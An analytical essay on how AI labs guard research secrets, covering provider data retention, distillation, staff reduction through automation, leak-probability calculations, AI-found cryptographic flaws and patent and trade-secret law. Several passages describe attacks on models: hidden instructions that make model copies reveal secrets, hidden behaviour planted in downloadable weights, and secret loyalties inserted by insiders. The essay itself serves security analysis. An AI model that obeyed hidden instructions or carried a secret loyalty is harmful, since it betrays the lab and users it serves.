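Model developers have good reasons to keep some data. A person planning a cyberattack can split the work into requests that each look harmless, and a provider that keeps nothing can judge each request only as it arrives. With 30 days of records, it can see that one account has asked for all the parts. OpenAI gave "a new level of accountability" for how customers would use Astra, then its forthcoming model, as part of its reason for the decision on Cursor.

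A provider could keep only the prompts that an automatic check flags, as a lab could with its own traces. That would suit most customers but help AI labs less. Safety researchers write attacks to test whether a model resists them, so their prompts would often look suspicious. The provider would therefore keep more of a lab's most sensitive work than of an ordinary company's.

Providers also have research secrets to protect from their customers. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* reports, citing The Information, that xAI trained its coding model on Claude's answers for months. This practice, called distillation, gives a competitor some of a model's abilities but not the methods behind them. Musk has admitted in court that xAI used OpenAI's models "partially" to train Grok, and called the practice industry standard. According to OpenAI, xAI's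 own terms of service are similar to those it broke.

To keep competitors out, a provider has to know who is behind each request, which is difficult when requests arrive through a tool with many customers. Cursor, one such tool, was pivotal to the discovery that xAI was using Claude, according to people who spoke to VentureBeat. xAI's co-founder Tony Wu told staff that Cursor had described the cutoff as a policy for all of Anthropic's major competitors. A lab would prefer to be anonymous, so that nobody could pick its prompts out of millions, but the provider has to identify the lab to enforce its ban.

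The ban can also lead employees to put secrets where they are less protected. After Anthropic withdrew official access, xAI's engineers reportedly kept using Claude through personal accounts and an intermediary called Blackbox AI. A personal account usually comes with weaker promises than a business contract, and the employer can't delete what is in it. An intermediary adds another company that can read the prompts. Unapproved use also happens without a ban. Bloomberg cites surveys in which about four in ten employees admitted to putting sensitive workplace information into AI tools without permission. A lab that forbids an outside tool therefore has to block it on the network and offer a good substitute.

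### What it costs to keep research inside

A contract under which the provider keeps no prompts is the easiest protection to adopt. It leaves nothing for a later intruder, owner or court to find. But the provider still has to process each prompt to answer it, and the lab can't verify that the provider then deleted it. The protection also depends on the provider's agreements with its own suppliers. Cursor's customers relied partly on Cursor's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Futurum warned that the arrangements for customers' data were open to renegotiation after SpaceX's offer.

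A lab can avoid these companies by downloading a model's weights and running it on its own machines. Its prompts then never leave the lab, and nobody can withdraw the model or change its terms. Downloadable models can be good enough to build a business on. Cursor, for example, developed Composer from Kimi 2.5, a Chinese one, though daily.dev notes that analysts saw a governance problem in that choice. A lab should run such a model without internet access, in case someone planted hidden behaviour in it. Running the model also takes up chips that the lab could have used for experiments.

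RAND's level 4 bans outside coding assistants, whatever their providers promise by contract. The ban makes sense against state hackers, who can attack the provider instead of the lab. But a lab could adopt level 4 for its weights without adopting the ban, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rate the security of weights and of research secrets separately. They mention that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its secrets. That company's weights would be well protected, but its researchers could still paste the recipe for its models into a competitor's assistant.

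Using only in-house models complies with the ban, though an assistant trained on the lab's own code needs the same protection as the secrets in that code. The main drawback is that another company's model may be better at research. When xAI lost access to Claude, Wu told the team, "We will get a hit on productivity", in an email quoted in Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding*. Wu added that the loss would push xAI to develop its own coding tools. SpaceX, by then xAI's owner, later spent $60 billion on a coding tool.

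How much risk a better model is worth can be put as a simple ratio. If an outside model saves a lab S on a project, and a leak of the project's secret would cost it V, the model is worth using only if it raises the probability of a leak by less than

p = S / V

The invented agent lab needed four hundred experiments at $2,000 each to find its recipe. If a rival's model would have found it in 250, the lab would have saved $300,000. If a leak would cost $15 million, using the rival's model breaks even when the probability of a leak is 2 per cent. Nobody knows the real probability for any provider, and the Dragos test doesn't establish it. A lab whose own model is as good as any rival's would save almost nothing by using another, so the ban costs it almost nothing. A lab that is far behind loses a great deal by forgoing the best model, and it may have few secrets that the model's developer doesn't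 already know.

Most labs are somewhere in between and could divide the work. An outside model can fix a web page or convert a file format without being shown anything about training methods, while an in-house model handles everything in a compartment. The lab has to divide the work before the tool assembles the prompt, because coding tools attach files that the researcher didn't choose. A lab could give the outside tool a separate copy of its code without the restricted folders, so the tool could not attach the training recipe.

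## Fewer people who know: the case for automation and its limits

A lab whose AI agents do most of the research may be able to tell its secrets to fewer people. People talk, change jobs and take bribes. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ranked leaks through people as the greatest threat. If 20 employees know a training recipe instead of 200, the other 180 can't leak it. But the lab gains nothing if as much leaks through its models and logs as would have leaked through those 180 people.

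### The forecast published with AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain races a fictional Chinese one. In a supplement, *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how many OpenBrain employees would know the company's key secrets. He imagined selecting the most useful 20 kilobytes, roughly 3,000 words, of the past month's sensitive information. He counted employees who had access to more than a tenth of that text.

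| Date | Employees with key secrets | Of these, leaking to China | Research speed compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1,000 | 5 | 1.05 times |
| December 2025 | 1,500 | 10 | 1.3 times |
| December 2026 | 2,000 | 20 | 2 times |
| April 2027 | 300 | 3 | 5 times |
| August 2027 | 200 | 1 | 25 times |
| December 2027 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 times |

In the scenario, the number of informed employees at OpenBrain doubles during the first two years because the company keeps hiring, even though AI does more of the work. The number then falls by 85 per cent in four months. China steals OpenBrain's best model early in 2027, the US government steps in, and the company dismisses some people and cuts others off from information. Automation makes these cuts feasible, but much of the pressure to make them comes from the fear of spies.

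Dean expected secrets to leak mainly because employees can reproduce them from memory, for a spy or for a new employer. He also thought a fairly amateur attacker might succeed by paying an office cleaner $5,000 or tricking an employee with a fake message, and that better-funded attackers might get in through a messaging platform such as Slack. Having fewer employees who know a secret does little to stop a bribed cleaner if the secret is still on someone's screen.

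The estimated share of employees who leak starts at 0.5 per cent, which Dean considered roughly consistent with the share of spies among the top 1,000 people on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. He also drew on a poll of ten people at a security workshop, who put the chance that 200 top AI researchers on a US government project would include at least one spy or coerced person at 51 per cent, even if the project tried to screen them out. If all 200 were equally and independently likely to be compromised, each would have about a 0.36 per cent chance of being so, and a group of 100 would still have a 30 per cent chance of including one. The zero in the last row is therefore plausible but far from certain. To reach the highest level of security, Dean assumed that OpenBrain would not only have a smaller staff but also relocate its researchers, disconnect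 its computers from outside networks and use AI to watch for spies.

The forecast peaks in December 2026, so it is too early to check the fall it predicts. Dean did not expect American companies to tighten office and staff security much before the end of 2026. But OpenAI was already limiting projects to cleared staff by mid-2025, which shows that a company can exclude people before AI can replace them, if it accepts slower work.

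### Leaks from 200 people and from 20

Suppose each person who knows the invented lab's training recipe has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year. This figure is invented. It happens to match Dean's starting estimate, but his is the share of employees who are already leaking. If q is each person's yearly chance, n is the number of people, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is

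L = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 200 people, this comes to about 63 per cent a year. With 20, it is about 9.5 per cent. If the new models and logs together have a chance m of leaking the recipe, the total becomes

L = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ (1 − m)

and the gain from having fewer people disappears when m is high enough to bring the total back to 63 per cent.

| People who know the recipe | Yearly chance that a person leaks it | Risk from models and logs that cancels the gain |
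|---|---|---|
| 200 | 63% | 0% |
| 150 | 53% | 22% |
| 100 | 39% | 39% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 59% |

A 59 per cent yearly chance of a leak is high. If it were spread evenly over prompts, traces, agent memory, code and weights, each would need about a 16.5 per cent chance of leaking the recipe every year. A reasonably careful lab should do better. If its models and logs together had a 20 per cent chance of leaking it, the total risk with 20 people would be 28 per cent, less than half the original risk.

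The same calculation is much less favourable to a lab that adopts agents but still tells everyone. With 200 informed people, the additional 20 per cent raises the total from 63 to 71 per cent. A lab that cuts the number only to 150 ends up with almost the same total as it started with.

Each person's chance of leaking could also change as the group shrinks. RAND assumes that a criminal group can spend up to $1 million on an operation, which is $5,000 for each of 200 employees or $50,000 for each of 20. For the 20 to leak as often as the 200 did, each would need a yearly chance of about 4.9 per cent, nearly ten times the original figure. A lab can also screen and monitor 20 people more thoroughly, which could lower that chance. Dean assumed that during OpenBrain's lockdown, greater efforts by spies and tighter control of employees would roughly cancel out.

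### Why copies of a model don't count as separate people

Colleagues read the same chat channels, fall for the same fake messages and follow one another to new jobs, so their leaks are not independent. As an extreme case, suppose the 200 people form ten teams of 20, and the members of each team either all keep the recipe secret or all leak it. Each person's chance of leaking is still 0.5 per cent, but the chance of at least one leak falls from 63 to about 5 per cent. Real employees are somewhere between full independence and this extreme, so the formula probably overstates both the danger from 200 people and the benefit of excluding 180 of them.

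Copies of one model have the same weights, so a hidden instruction that gets one copy to reveal the recipe will probably work on any other copy that has the recipe in its prompt. If 1,000 copies were like independent employees, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 99 per cent. If one shared flaw decided the outcome for all of them, the chance would be 0.5 per cent, the same as for a single copy.

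But there is little reason to think that a model would be as unlikely to leak secrets as an employee. An attacker with access to the same or a similar model can test thousands of hidden instructions in private and use only the one that works, but can't test a bribe this way before offering it to an employee. An attack that works may also reach copies of the model on many projects, so a single flaw could expose far more than one recipe.

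Shared weights also have an advantage for the lab. If it finds the flaw, it can correct the model once and replace every copy, whereas a security lecture affects each of 200 employees differently. A lab can estimate the risk better from how likely an attacker is to find a shared flaw, and what the affected copies could read, than from the number of copies.

The risks from people and logs are not independent either. If an intruder steals an administrator's password and uses it to copy the traces, that is both a human failure and a leak from the logs.

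### How much of the work still needs people

The share of code written by AI is the most widely quoted measure of automation. At Google it rose from 25 per cent of new code in October 2024 to 50 per cent by autumn 2025 and then 75 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human developers review all of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. About seven months later, articles reported that AI was writing that much of the code at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed this. The head of Claude Code has since stopped writing code by hand, but that doesn't establish the share for the whole company.

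A person who no longer types code may still need to know what it does. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI could have written most of that code, because an engineer who tells an agent what to change and corrects the result may write very little.

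The remaining 12 per cent also does not mean that 12 per cent fewer people need access. Suppose ten engineers make ten changes each, and agents take over 12 of the 100. If those 12 are spread evenly, each engineer still makes about nine changes and needs the same files as before.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, whereas Dean had expected AI to double OpenBrain's speed by this point. In late November, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Even on this more enthusiastic account, scientists are still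 involved, so some people need to know the methods.

AI may be worst at the work that requires the most knowledge of a secret. If a lab's agents mostly reuse existing ideas and struggle to pick out the key findings, people must still choose the questions and recognise the important results. In the invented agent lab, someone would have to suspect that the timing of the training text mattered and then see why experiments 37 and 38 failed separately, and that person would know the whole recipe.

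Agents could still reduce the number of people who know each secret without reducing staff. Two researchers found the recipe in the agent lab, compared with six in the human lab. A lab of 200 could divide into 100 pairs, each with its own secret and its own agents, without dismissing anyone. Google's 88 per cent doesn't show whether this is happening, because it measures changes, not how many people know about them. A lab could find out by counting how many employees read each secret in a year, in a file or in an agent's answer, and comparing the result with similar projects from before it used agents.

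How far this can go depends on whether AI becomes better at choosing questions and judging results. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of an expert workshop, describes AI as increasingly integral to research at leading companies and notes that some observers expect full automation to follow. Dean's forecast also depends on this improvement, since he predicts a sharp fall in the number of informed employees only once AI has made research at least five times faster.

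### Employees who leave with what they know

When OpenBrain goes from 2,000 informed employees to 300, some of the other 1,700 leave the company still knowing its recent secrets. Dean's count excludes these former employees because it covers only information from the past 30 days. That makes sense if the secrets quickly become outdated, but RAND puts their shelf life at anywhere from weeks to years.

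Suppose the invented lab's recipe stays valuable for two years and the lab dismisses 180 of the 200 people who know it. All 200 still know it for those two years. If each person's chance of leaking stays the same, the yearly risk of a leak from them is still 63 per cent, and the lab's models and logs add to that risk. Each dismissed person's chance of leaking might even rise, since they need new jobs and the lab can no longer monitor them. Keeping the 180 employed but not telling them new secrets would be safer, though more expensive.

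Competitors hire people for their experience. In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sent staff a memo that named eleven recruits to a new AI lab, seven of whom had worked at OpenAI. The memo described many of them by the models they had helped create. This doesn't show that any of them revealed a secret, and much of what an experienced researcher brings is general skill. But skill and secrets are hard to separate. For example, a researcher who has watched a training run collapse will avoid the same settings in the next job.

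Automation could reduce this problem gradually. If agents run the experiments and only two people read the results, the colleagues who leave next year will never have learned the recipe. The benefit is greatest for secrets that a lab discovers after it starts working this way.

### What the remaining few can see and do

An employee with agents may see much more than one without them. Suppose that each of the lab's 200 employees knows 5 per cent of its secrets, and that after the change 20 employees can each see 50 per cent by asking their agents. If s is the share each person can see, the expected share lost in a year, counting a secret twice if two people leak it, is

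n × q × s

For the 200 employees, this is 200 × 0.005 × 0.05, or 5 per cent. For the 20, it is 20 × 0.005 × 0.5, which is also 5 per cent. Leaks are ten times rarer with 20 employees, but each one is ten times larger. To benefit from having fewer people, the lab must also limit what each person's agents can read.

Administrators may see even more. Someone who maintains the trace store might never take part in an experiment but could copy the records of all four hundred. The staff who manage the weights of an internal model have similar access to whatever it has memorized. Five administrators who could read everything, each with the same 0.5 per cent chance of leaking, would add 2.5 percentage points to the expected loss. They would not appear on a list of informed researchers, even though a spy looking for someone to bribe would consider them. The lab can reduce this risk by giving the encryption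 keys to other people, so that administrators can move and back up files without reading them.

A small group can also misuse what it knows. *AI Integrity*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concerns secret or unauthorised changes to AI systems, including secret loyalties. A model with a secret loyalty works normally for most users but covertly serves a particular person or group. The few people who understand how a lab trains its models would be well placed to add one, and strict compartments would keep their colleagues from noticing. IAPS argues that protection against such changes gets too little attention compared with keeping information secret.

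A smaller group is less likely to leak a secret, but also less likely to report misuse. Suppose each informed employee has a 2 per cent chance of noticing and reporting a particular misuse. The chance that at least one person reports it is 98 per cent with 200 employees and 33 per cent with 20. It could be lower if the 20 are friends or owe their jobs to the same manager. Outside checks could make up for some of the lost scrutiny, and a lab can also admit a few people whose job is to look for misuse. Adding five reviewers, each with a 20 per cent chance of catching and reporting it, would raise the chance of a report from 33 to 78 per cent, and the chance that a person leaks the recipe from 9.5 to 11.8 per cent. The reviewers would need to report to someone outside the group, or the people they were checking could overrule them.

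## Results found by AI: secrecy, rediscovery and the law

A lab can lose its lead even if its employees never leak, because a competitor's model may make the same discovery. OpenAI and Anthropic faced this problem in 2026, when researchers testing their unreleased models found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private online.

### Restricting a finding and the model behind it

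In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that the two companies had found the weaknesses separately and promptly reported them to the US government. The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They see no immediate threat to the public but now intend to move their own systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

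They are also adding safeguards to their models, including internal ones, to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Without such safeguards, someone who can't open the file describing a weakness could ask the model to look for weaknesses. Unlike extraction, this doesn't require the model to have memorized the finding, or even to have been trained on it. The model only needs the ability that led to the finding. The companies have therefore also tightened security around their most capable models.

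These safeguards may lead a model to refuse legitimate users as well as attackers, since a bank testing its own encryption asks much the same questions as someone trying to break it. A thief who has the weights may be able to remove the refusals by fine-tuning. The safeguards also cover only two companies' models, and the statement acknowledges that "American labs are not the only research labs".

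Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, described two earlier results in detail, neither of which affected any system in use. The company therefore seems to have withheld the later findings because of the damage they could do, not because AI had found them.

The government reportedly wanted to limit the research too. The New York Times reported on 3 December that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency. A Reuters article, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites unnamed sources who said Google had paused as well. They also said the NSA was considering security clearances for researchers, a right to see significant findings first, and limits on what commercial users could do. *The NSA's secret scramble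 to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The joint statement does not mention a pause.

According to VandeHei, one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work. A pause reduces that risk by leaving fewer findings to steal, but the models can still produce such findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

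*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI labs, so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, quotes a shorter version of the objection, that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on her business interests.

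This argument is good against keeping a weakness secret forever, but weaker against a delay of a few months, which could give companies time to replace vulnerable systems before anyone else finds the weakness. Goldwasser accepts that fixes take time. But a pause in research also delays defenders in learning which other systems they need to replace, and it does little for them if a foreign lab's model is nearly as good.

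The public warning may itself help attackers, because knowing that a weakness exists gives them more reason to pay for a search. But the companies could hardly ask everyone to change their encryption without explaining that something was wrong. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and describes ten days of rumours that made the danger sound far worse than it was. The official account was not entirely clear either. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), on 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

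Since the companies have not described the weaknesses, outsiders can't tell whether both found the same ones. They can test for rediscovery better on a problem on which both companies published.

### Two answers to the same problem

The 3-SAT problem has n switches and a list of rules. Each rule gives a position for three of the switches, and at least one of the three must be in that position. The task is to find a setting of all the switches that satisfies every rule, or to show that none exists. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, and each extra switch doubles the number.

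Clever methods can avoid trying every setting, but the known ones still took exponentially longer as switches were added. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this was unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis says that for some fixed number δ greater than zero, no method can solve every case in fewer than about

2^(δn)

steps. OpenAI published a refutation on 26 October 2026, with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step (Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, gives the date). Anthropic posted its own the next day, also checked in Lean. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, so for large enough n it beats the supposed limit whatever δ is.

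Anthropic says an internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens in the process. At an illustrative price of $50 per million tokens, those tokens would cost $700, not counting any failed attempts. The paper describes OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent.

If the date of 16 October is right, Anthropic is unlikely to have copied OpenAI's published proof. But that date comes from Anthropic, which posted its paper only after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI must also have had its result for some time before announcing it. It had asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the checking and release, and he brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026),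 OpenAI did not ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement.

Someone at Anthropic could therefore have heard that the hypothesis was false before the announcement, though there is no evidence that anyone did. "No human input" leaves open who chose the problem and why, and a researcher who had heard a rumour might have set a model to work on it. The original prompt and a dated trace would help to settle whether that happened.

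The two models had probably learned from much of the same published mathematics, so they were not strictly independent. This overlap makes rediscovery more likely, because if one model can find a method, another trained on similar material may be able to find it too.

Even if Anthropic had heard a rumour, its model still found a method by itself, so OpenAI could have guarded its proof perfectly and still lost its lead. One pair of results doesn't show how often this happens. Several labs had reason to try the Exponential Time Hypothesis because it was famous, whereas only one lab might think to ask an obscure question about its own training data.

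### Why a training recipe may stay secret longer

A model that searches for a proof can produce a thousand wrong ones without much harm, because a computer can reject them automatically. Some attacks on cryptography are also easy to check. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can run the code for a complete attack to see whether it works, but subtler results may need human experts to check exactly what a formal proof proves.

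A training recipe is harder to confirm. A rival's model might suggest changing the text at 60 per cent of the run and halving the weight adjustments, but it might suggest hundreds of other plausible changes too. To find out which one works, the rival has to train models. If g is the cost of producing a suggestion, v the cost of testing it and p the chance that it is right, the expected cost of finding the answer is

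(g + v) / p

At the hypothetical agent lab's price of $2,000 per experiment, with one good suggestion in 400, the search would cost about $800,000. If producing a suggestion and checking it by computer each cost ten cents, the same search would cost $80. The recipe might also work in a small model but fail in a large one, so the rival may need another, much more expensive test before relying on it.

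Some research secrets lack this protection because they are quick to test. A change to pre-training may take weeks to test, but an engineer can check in minutes whether a new way of running a finished model is faster and gives the same answers. A rival's agents could therefore try thousands of variations overnight. Better models will also make better suggestions, which raises p. If one suggestion in ten were right, the search for the recipe would cost only about $20,000.

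The difference affects how much a lab gains from better security. Suppose a secret leaks at an average rate of ℓ times a year, and each of k rivals would rediscover it at an average rate of ρ times a year. If these rates stay constant, the secret lasts on average

T = 1 / (ℓ + kρ)

years. The table assumes three rivals and, where leaks are possible, one leak every five years on average. All the rates are invented.

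| Type of secret | Rediscovery rate for each rival | Average life with leaks | Average life without leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap to check | Once in 2 years | 7 months | 8 months |
| Expensive to check | Once in 20 years | 34 months | 80 months |

Preventing every leak adds one month to the life of the first secret and almost four years to the life of the second. A lab with a limited security budget should therefore spend more of it on recipes that rivals would struggle to confirm. In practice rediscovery rates don't stay constant, because the release of a better model could raise them for every rival at once.

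### Patents need a human inventor

A patent would protect a lab against rediscovery, at least in law. The owner can stop others from using the invention for up to about twenty years, even others who invented it independently. In return, the owner has to publish a description that lets other specialists make and use the invention.

In the United States, a patent's inventor must be human. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied for patents that named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the federal appeals court that handles patent cases ruled against him because the Patent Act requires an inventor to be an individual, meaning a natural person. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

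A person can still use AI to invent something. In 2024 the US Patent Office issued guidance requiring a significant human contribution to each claimed invention. In November 2025 it replaced that guidance with the ordinary test of conception, under which AI is a tool and a person must have formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Under either approach, an invention can't be patented if no person contributed significantly to it.

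Anthropic's 3-SAT method would fail this test if its core really came from the model alone. Even if it passed, American courts treat a mathematical method by itself as an abstract idea, which can't be patented. Training techniques have a better chance. In *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025), a Patent Office panel withdrew an abstract-idea rejection of a method for training a model on new tasks without losing its ability to do old ones.

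The six researchers in the hypothetical human lab might therefore be able to patent their recipe if it was new and not obvious. The agent lab would find this harder because its two researchers had only a research plan, not a complete invention. They suspected that the timing of the text mattered, but the agents found the right moment and discovered that the adjustments had to change as well.

The result would be different if the researchers had thought of both changes and used agents only to test them. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), the patent appeals court held that a company's scientists had invented the use of the drug AZT against HIV because they had formed the idea before outside researchers tested it. The agent lab's traces could support the researchers' claim to have thought of the changes, or show that an agent made the decisive suggestion.

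Ryan Abbott, a law professor who represented Thaler, argued in *I Think, Therefore I Invent* (2016) that recognising AI as an inventor would encourage people to develop inventive machines and to disclose what the machines produce. In *Thaler*, the court called such policy arguments speculative and said they had no basis in the text of the law. The court was interpreting a statute, so its decision doesn't show that Abbott is wrong about the incentives.

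However, the human-inventor rule probably affects training recipes less than Abbott's argument implies, because many labs would prefer secrecy even if they could get a patent. The Patent Office normally publishes an application after 18 months, and a competitor could then use the recipe inside its own data centre, where the patent owner would have trouble detecting it. The rule matters more for techniques that outsiders can see in a product, since a patent on those would be easier to enforce.

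A lab that keeps a technique secret also risks being sued if a rival's human researchers later invent the same technique and patent it. American law gives a defence to a company that had used the technique commercially for at least a year before the relevant filing or disclosure date, but a lab that had only just found the technique couldn't rely on this defence. Publishing the technique would generally stop others from patenting it later, but the lab would lose the secret.

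### Trade secrets that no employee understands

Trade secret law doesn't require an inventor. Under the state-level Uniform Trade Secrets Act and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can own a secret whether a person or a machine produced it. Neither law requires anyone at the company to understand the secret.

A lab may have results that its staff can use but can't explain. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper carries the label "Human understanding: some parts". Similarly, a lab could find a training program that works, and check some of its properties by computer, without anyone knowing why one of its steps is necessary.

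The secret must have economic value because competitors don't know it. A program that cuts training costs by a third can meet this test even if its owner doesn't understand it. But usefulness alone isn't enough, because keeping the program secret may give the lab no advantage if every competitor already has an equally good method. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor, argues in *The Value in Secrecy* (2022) that courts have often paid too little attention to this requirement. A lab could provide the evidence Hrdy wants by estimating how much computing a competitor would save with the program.

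The owner also has to take reasonable steps to keep the information secret. A lab can't separately restrict access to a discovery that nobody has noticed among thousands of traces, but access controls on all the traces might be enough. Showing the discovery to people who have no duty to keep it confidential is much riskier. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court said that such a disclosure ends the owner's property right. If OpenAI had wanted to keep its 3-SAT proof as a trade secret, sending it to outside experts without a confidentiality agreement could have ended that right. OpenAI lost nothing because it intended to publish the proof. A lab that sends a secret to an AI provider needs a contract that requires the provider to keep it confidential.

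Jeanne Fromer, another law professor, argued in *Machines as the New Oompa-Loompas* (2019) that automation can strengthen trade secrecy because it leaves fewer employees who could take a secret to another job. But automation doesn't prevent a competitor's machines from finding the secret themselves.

### When any good model can find the answer

Trade secret law permits independent discovery. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court gave this as one reason trade secrets offer weaker protection than patents. The Court also thought someone else would probably soon discover what an inventor kept secret. A competitor whose own model finds a secret recipe can use it freely, provided the model didn't learn it from stolen material.

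To be a trade secret, information must also not be "readily ascertainable" by proper means. If competitors could easily find it, even someone who copied it from the lab's files may have a defence. Federal law includes this requirement in its definition of a trade secret. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, leaves it out, but its courts let defendants raise the point as a defence.

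The traditional examples of readily ascertainable information are facts in trade journals and reference books. An answer that almost any good model gives to an ordinary question resembles these, even if nobody has published it. If a competitor asks a model how to schedule training text and gets the agent lab's recipe as the first suggestion in nine attempts out of ten, the lab would struggle to argue that the recipe was hard to discover.

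Suppose instead that the recipe is one of 400 suggestions, and testing each costs $2,000. The competitor can't tell which suggestion is right without testing them, and finding it would take about as much work as the lab did, so the recipe should still qualify. Cases between these two are harder. If the recipe is in a list of forty, testing the whole list costs $80,000, a tenth of what the lab spent. The statutes don't set a limit on the time or money it can take to find information that counts as readily ascertainable, so a court would have to decide.

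Abbott discusses a similar problem in patent law in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019). A patent can't cover something that would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. Abbott argues that once such people routinely use inventive machines, the law should judge obviousness by what the machines can do, which might eventually make almost everything obvious. If judges took the same approach to trade secrets, a lab that had leaked nothing could still lose legal protection when a better model came out.

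Recent rulings have favored owners more. In *Allstate v. Fougere* (2023), a federal appeals court protected spreadsheets of customer information because the whole collection would have been difficult to recreate, even though some of the contents were available elsewhere. In *Compulife v. Newman*, the defendants had used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a website where anyone could request them individually. The appeals court said in 2020 that the public availability of individual quotes didn't by itself clear the defendants, because no person could have collected so many by hand. In 2024 it upheld a finding of misappropriation.

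These rulings give a lab only limited protection. *Compulife* could help it against someone who used thousands of automated questions to extract a recipe from its model, but a competitor who asks its own model a research question takes nothing from the lab. *Fougere* depends on how hard the information is to recreate, and AI can make recreating it much easier. The rulings leave open what a court should do when competitors have machines that can easily find the answer, so they don't really contradict Abbott's argument.

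A court could test this by having experts question a model that was available when the alleged theft took place. They would ask what a competent competitor might have asked, repeat each question many times, and add up the cost of testing the wrong answers. The questions would have to come from people who didn't know the secret, because someone who knew it could unintentionally steer the model towards it. A newer model wouldn't be a fair substitute, because it might be more capable or might have been trained on the secret after it leaked.

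### Describing the secret and proving theft

A company that sues also has to say exactly what its secret is. In *Double Eagle Alloys v. Hooper* (2025), a metals company accused a former employee of copying its files before joining a competitor. It lost on appeal because it had described broad types of information without identifying what was secret in them. A lab that claimed "everything our agents learned about training" as its secret would probably fail for the same reason.

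When a company must describe its secret precisely depends on which law it sues under. In *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech* (2025), another appeals court held that federal law, unlike California's, doesn't require a precise description before the two sides exchange evidence. A lab that finds a suspicious similarity but doesn't yet know which part of its work a rival took may therefore prefer to sue under federal law, though it must still describe the secret precisely later.

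A lab can describe a result precisely even if nobody understands it. It can identify the exact file of code and use a proof in Lean to specify exactly what the program does. This would be enough if a rival copied the file. It is less useful if the rival's agents rewrote the program, because the lab would have to explain which unpublished idea remained in the new version. A model could write the explanation, but a human expert would have to defend it in court and might not be able to.

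The lab must also show that the rival took the secret instead of discovering it. If an employee moves to a competitor that soon starts using the same unusual method, a jury may infer that the employee brought it along. That inference is weaker when the competitor can plausibly say that its agents found the method independently. The two 3-SAT results would help such a defendant, because two companies announced solutions to the same famous problem a day apart.

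Labs can prepare for this dispute by keeping dated traces of important discoveries, although those traces are also worth stealing. A lab can prove the date without revealing the discovery by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the fingerprint and check that it matches. If Anthropic had published the hash of its 3-SAT proof on 16 October, outsiders could now confirm that it had the proof by then, but not whether a rumour had prompted the search.

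## What outsiders can check about secret internal models

A published hash can show when a lab had a result, but an outsider can judge whether a secret model is safe only by reading evidence that the public can't see. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published a review based on such evidence from Anthropic.

### What METR read and the public did not

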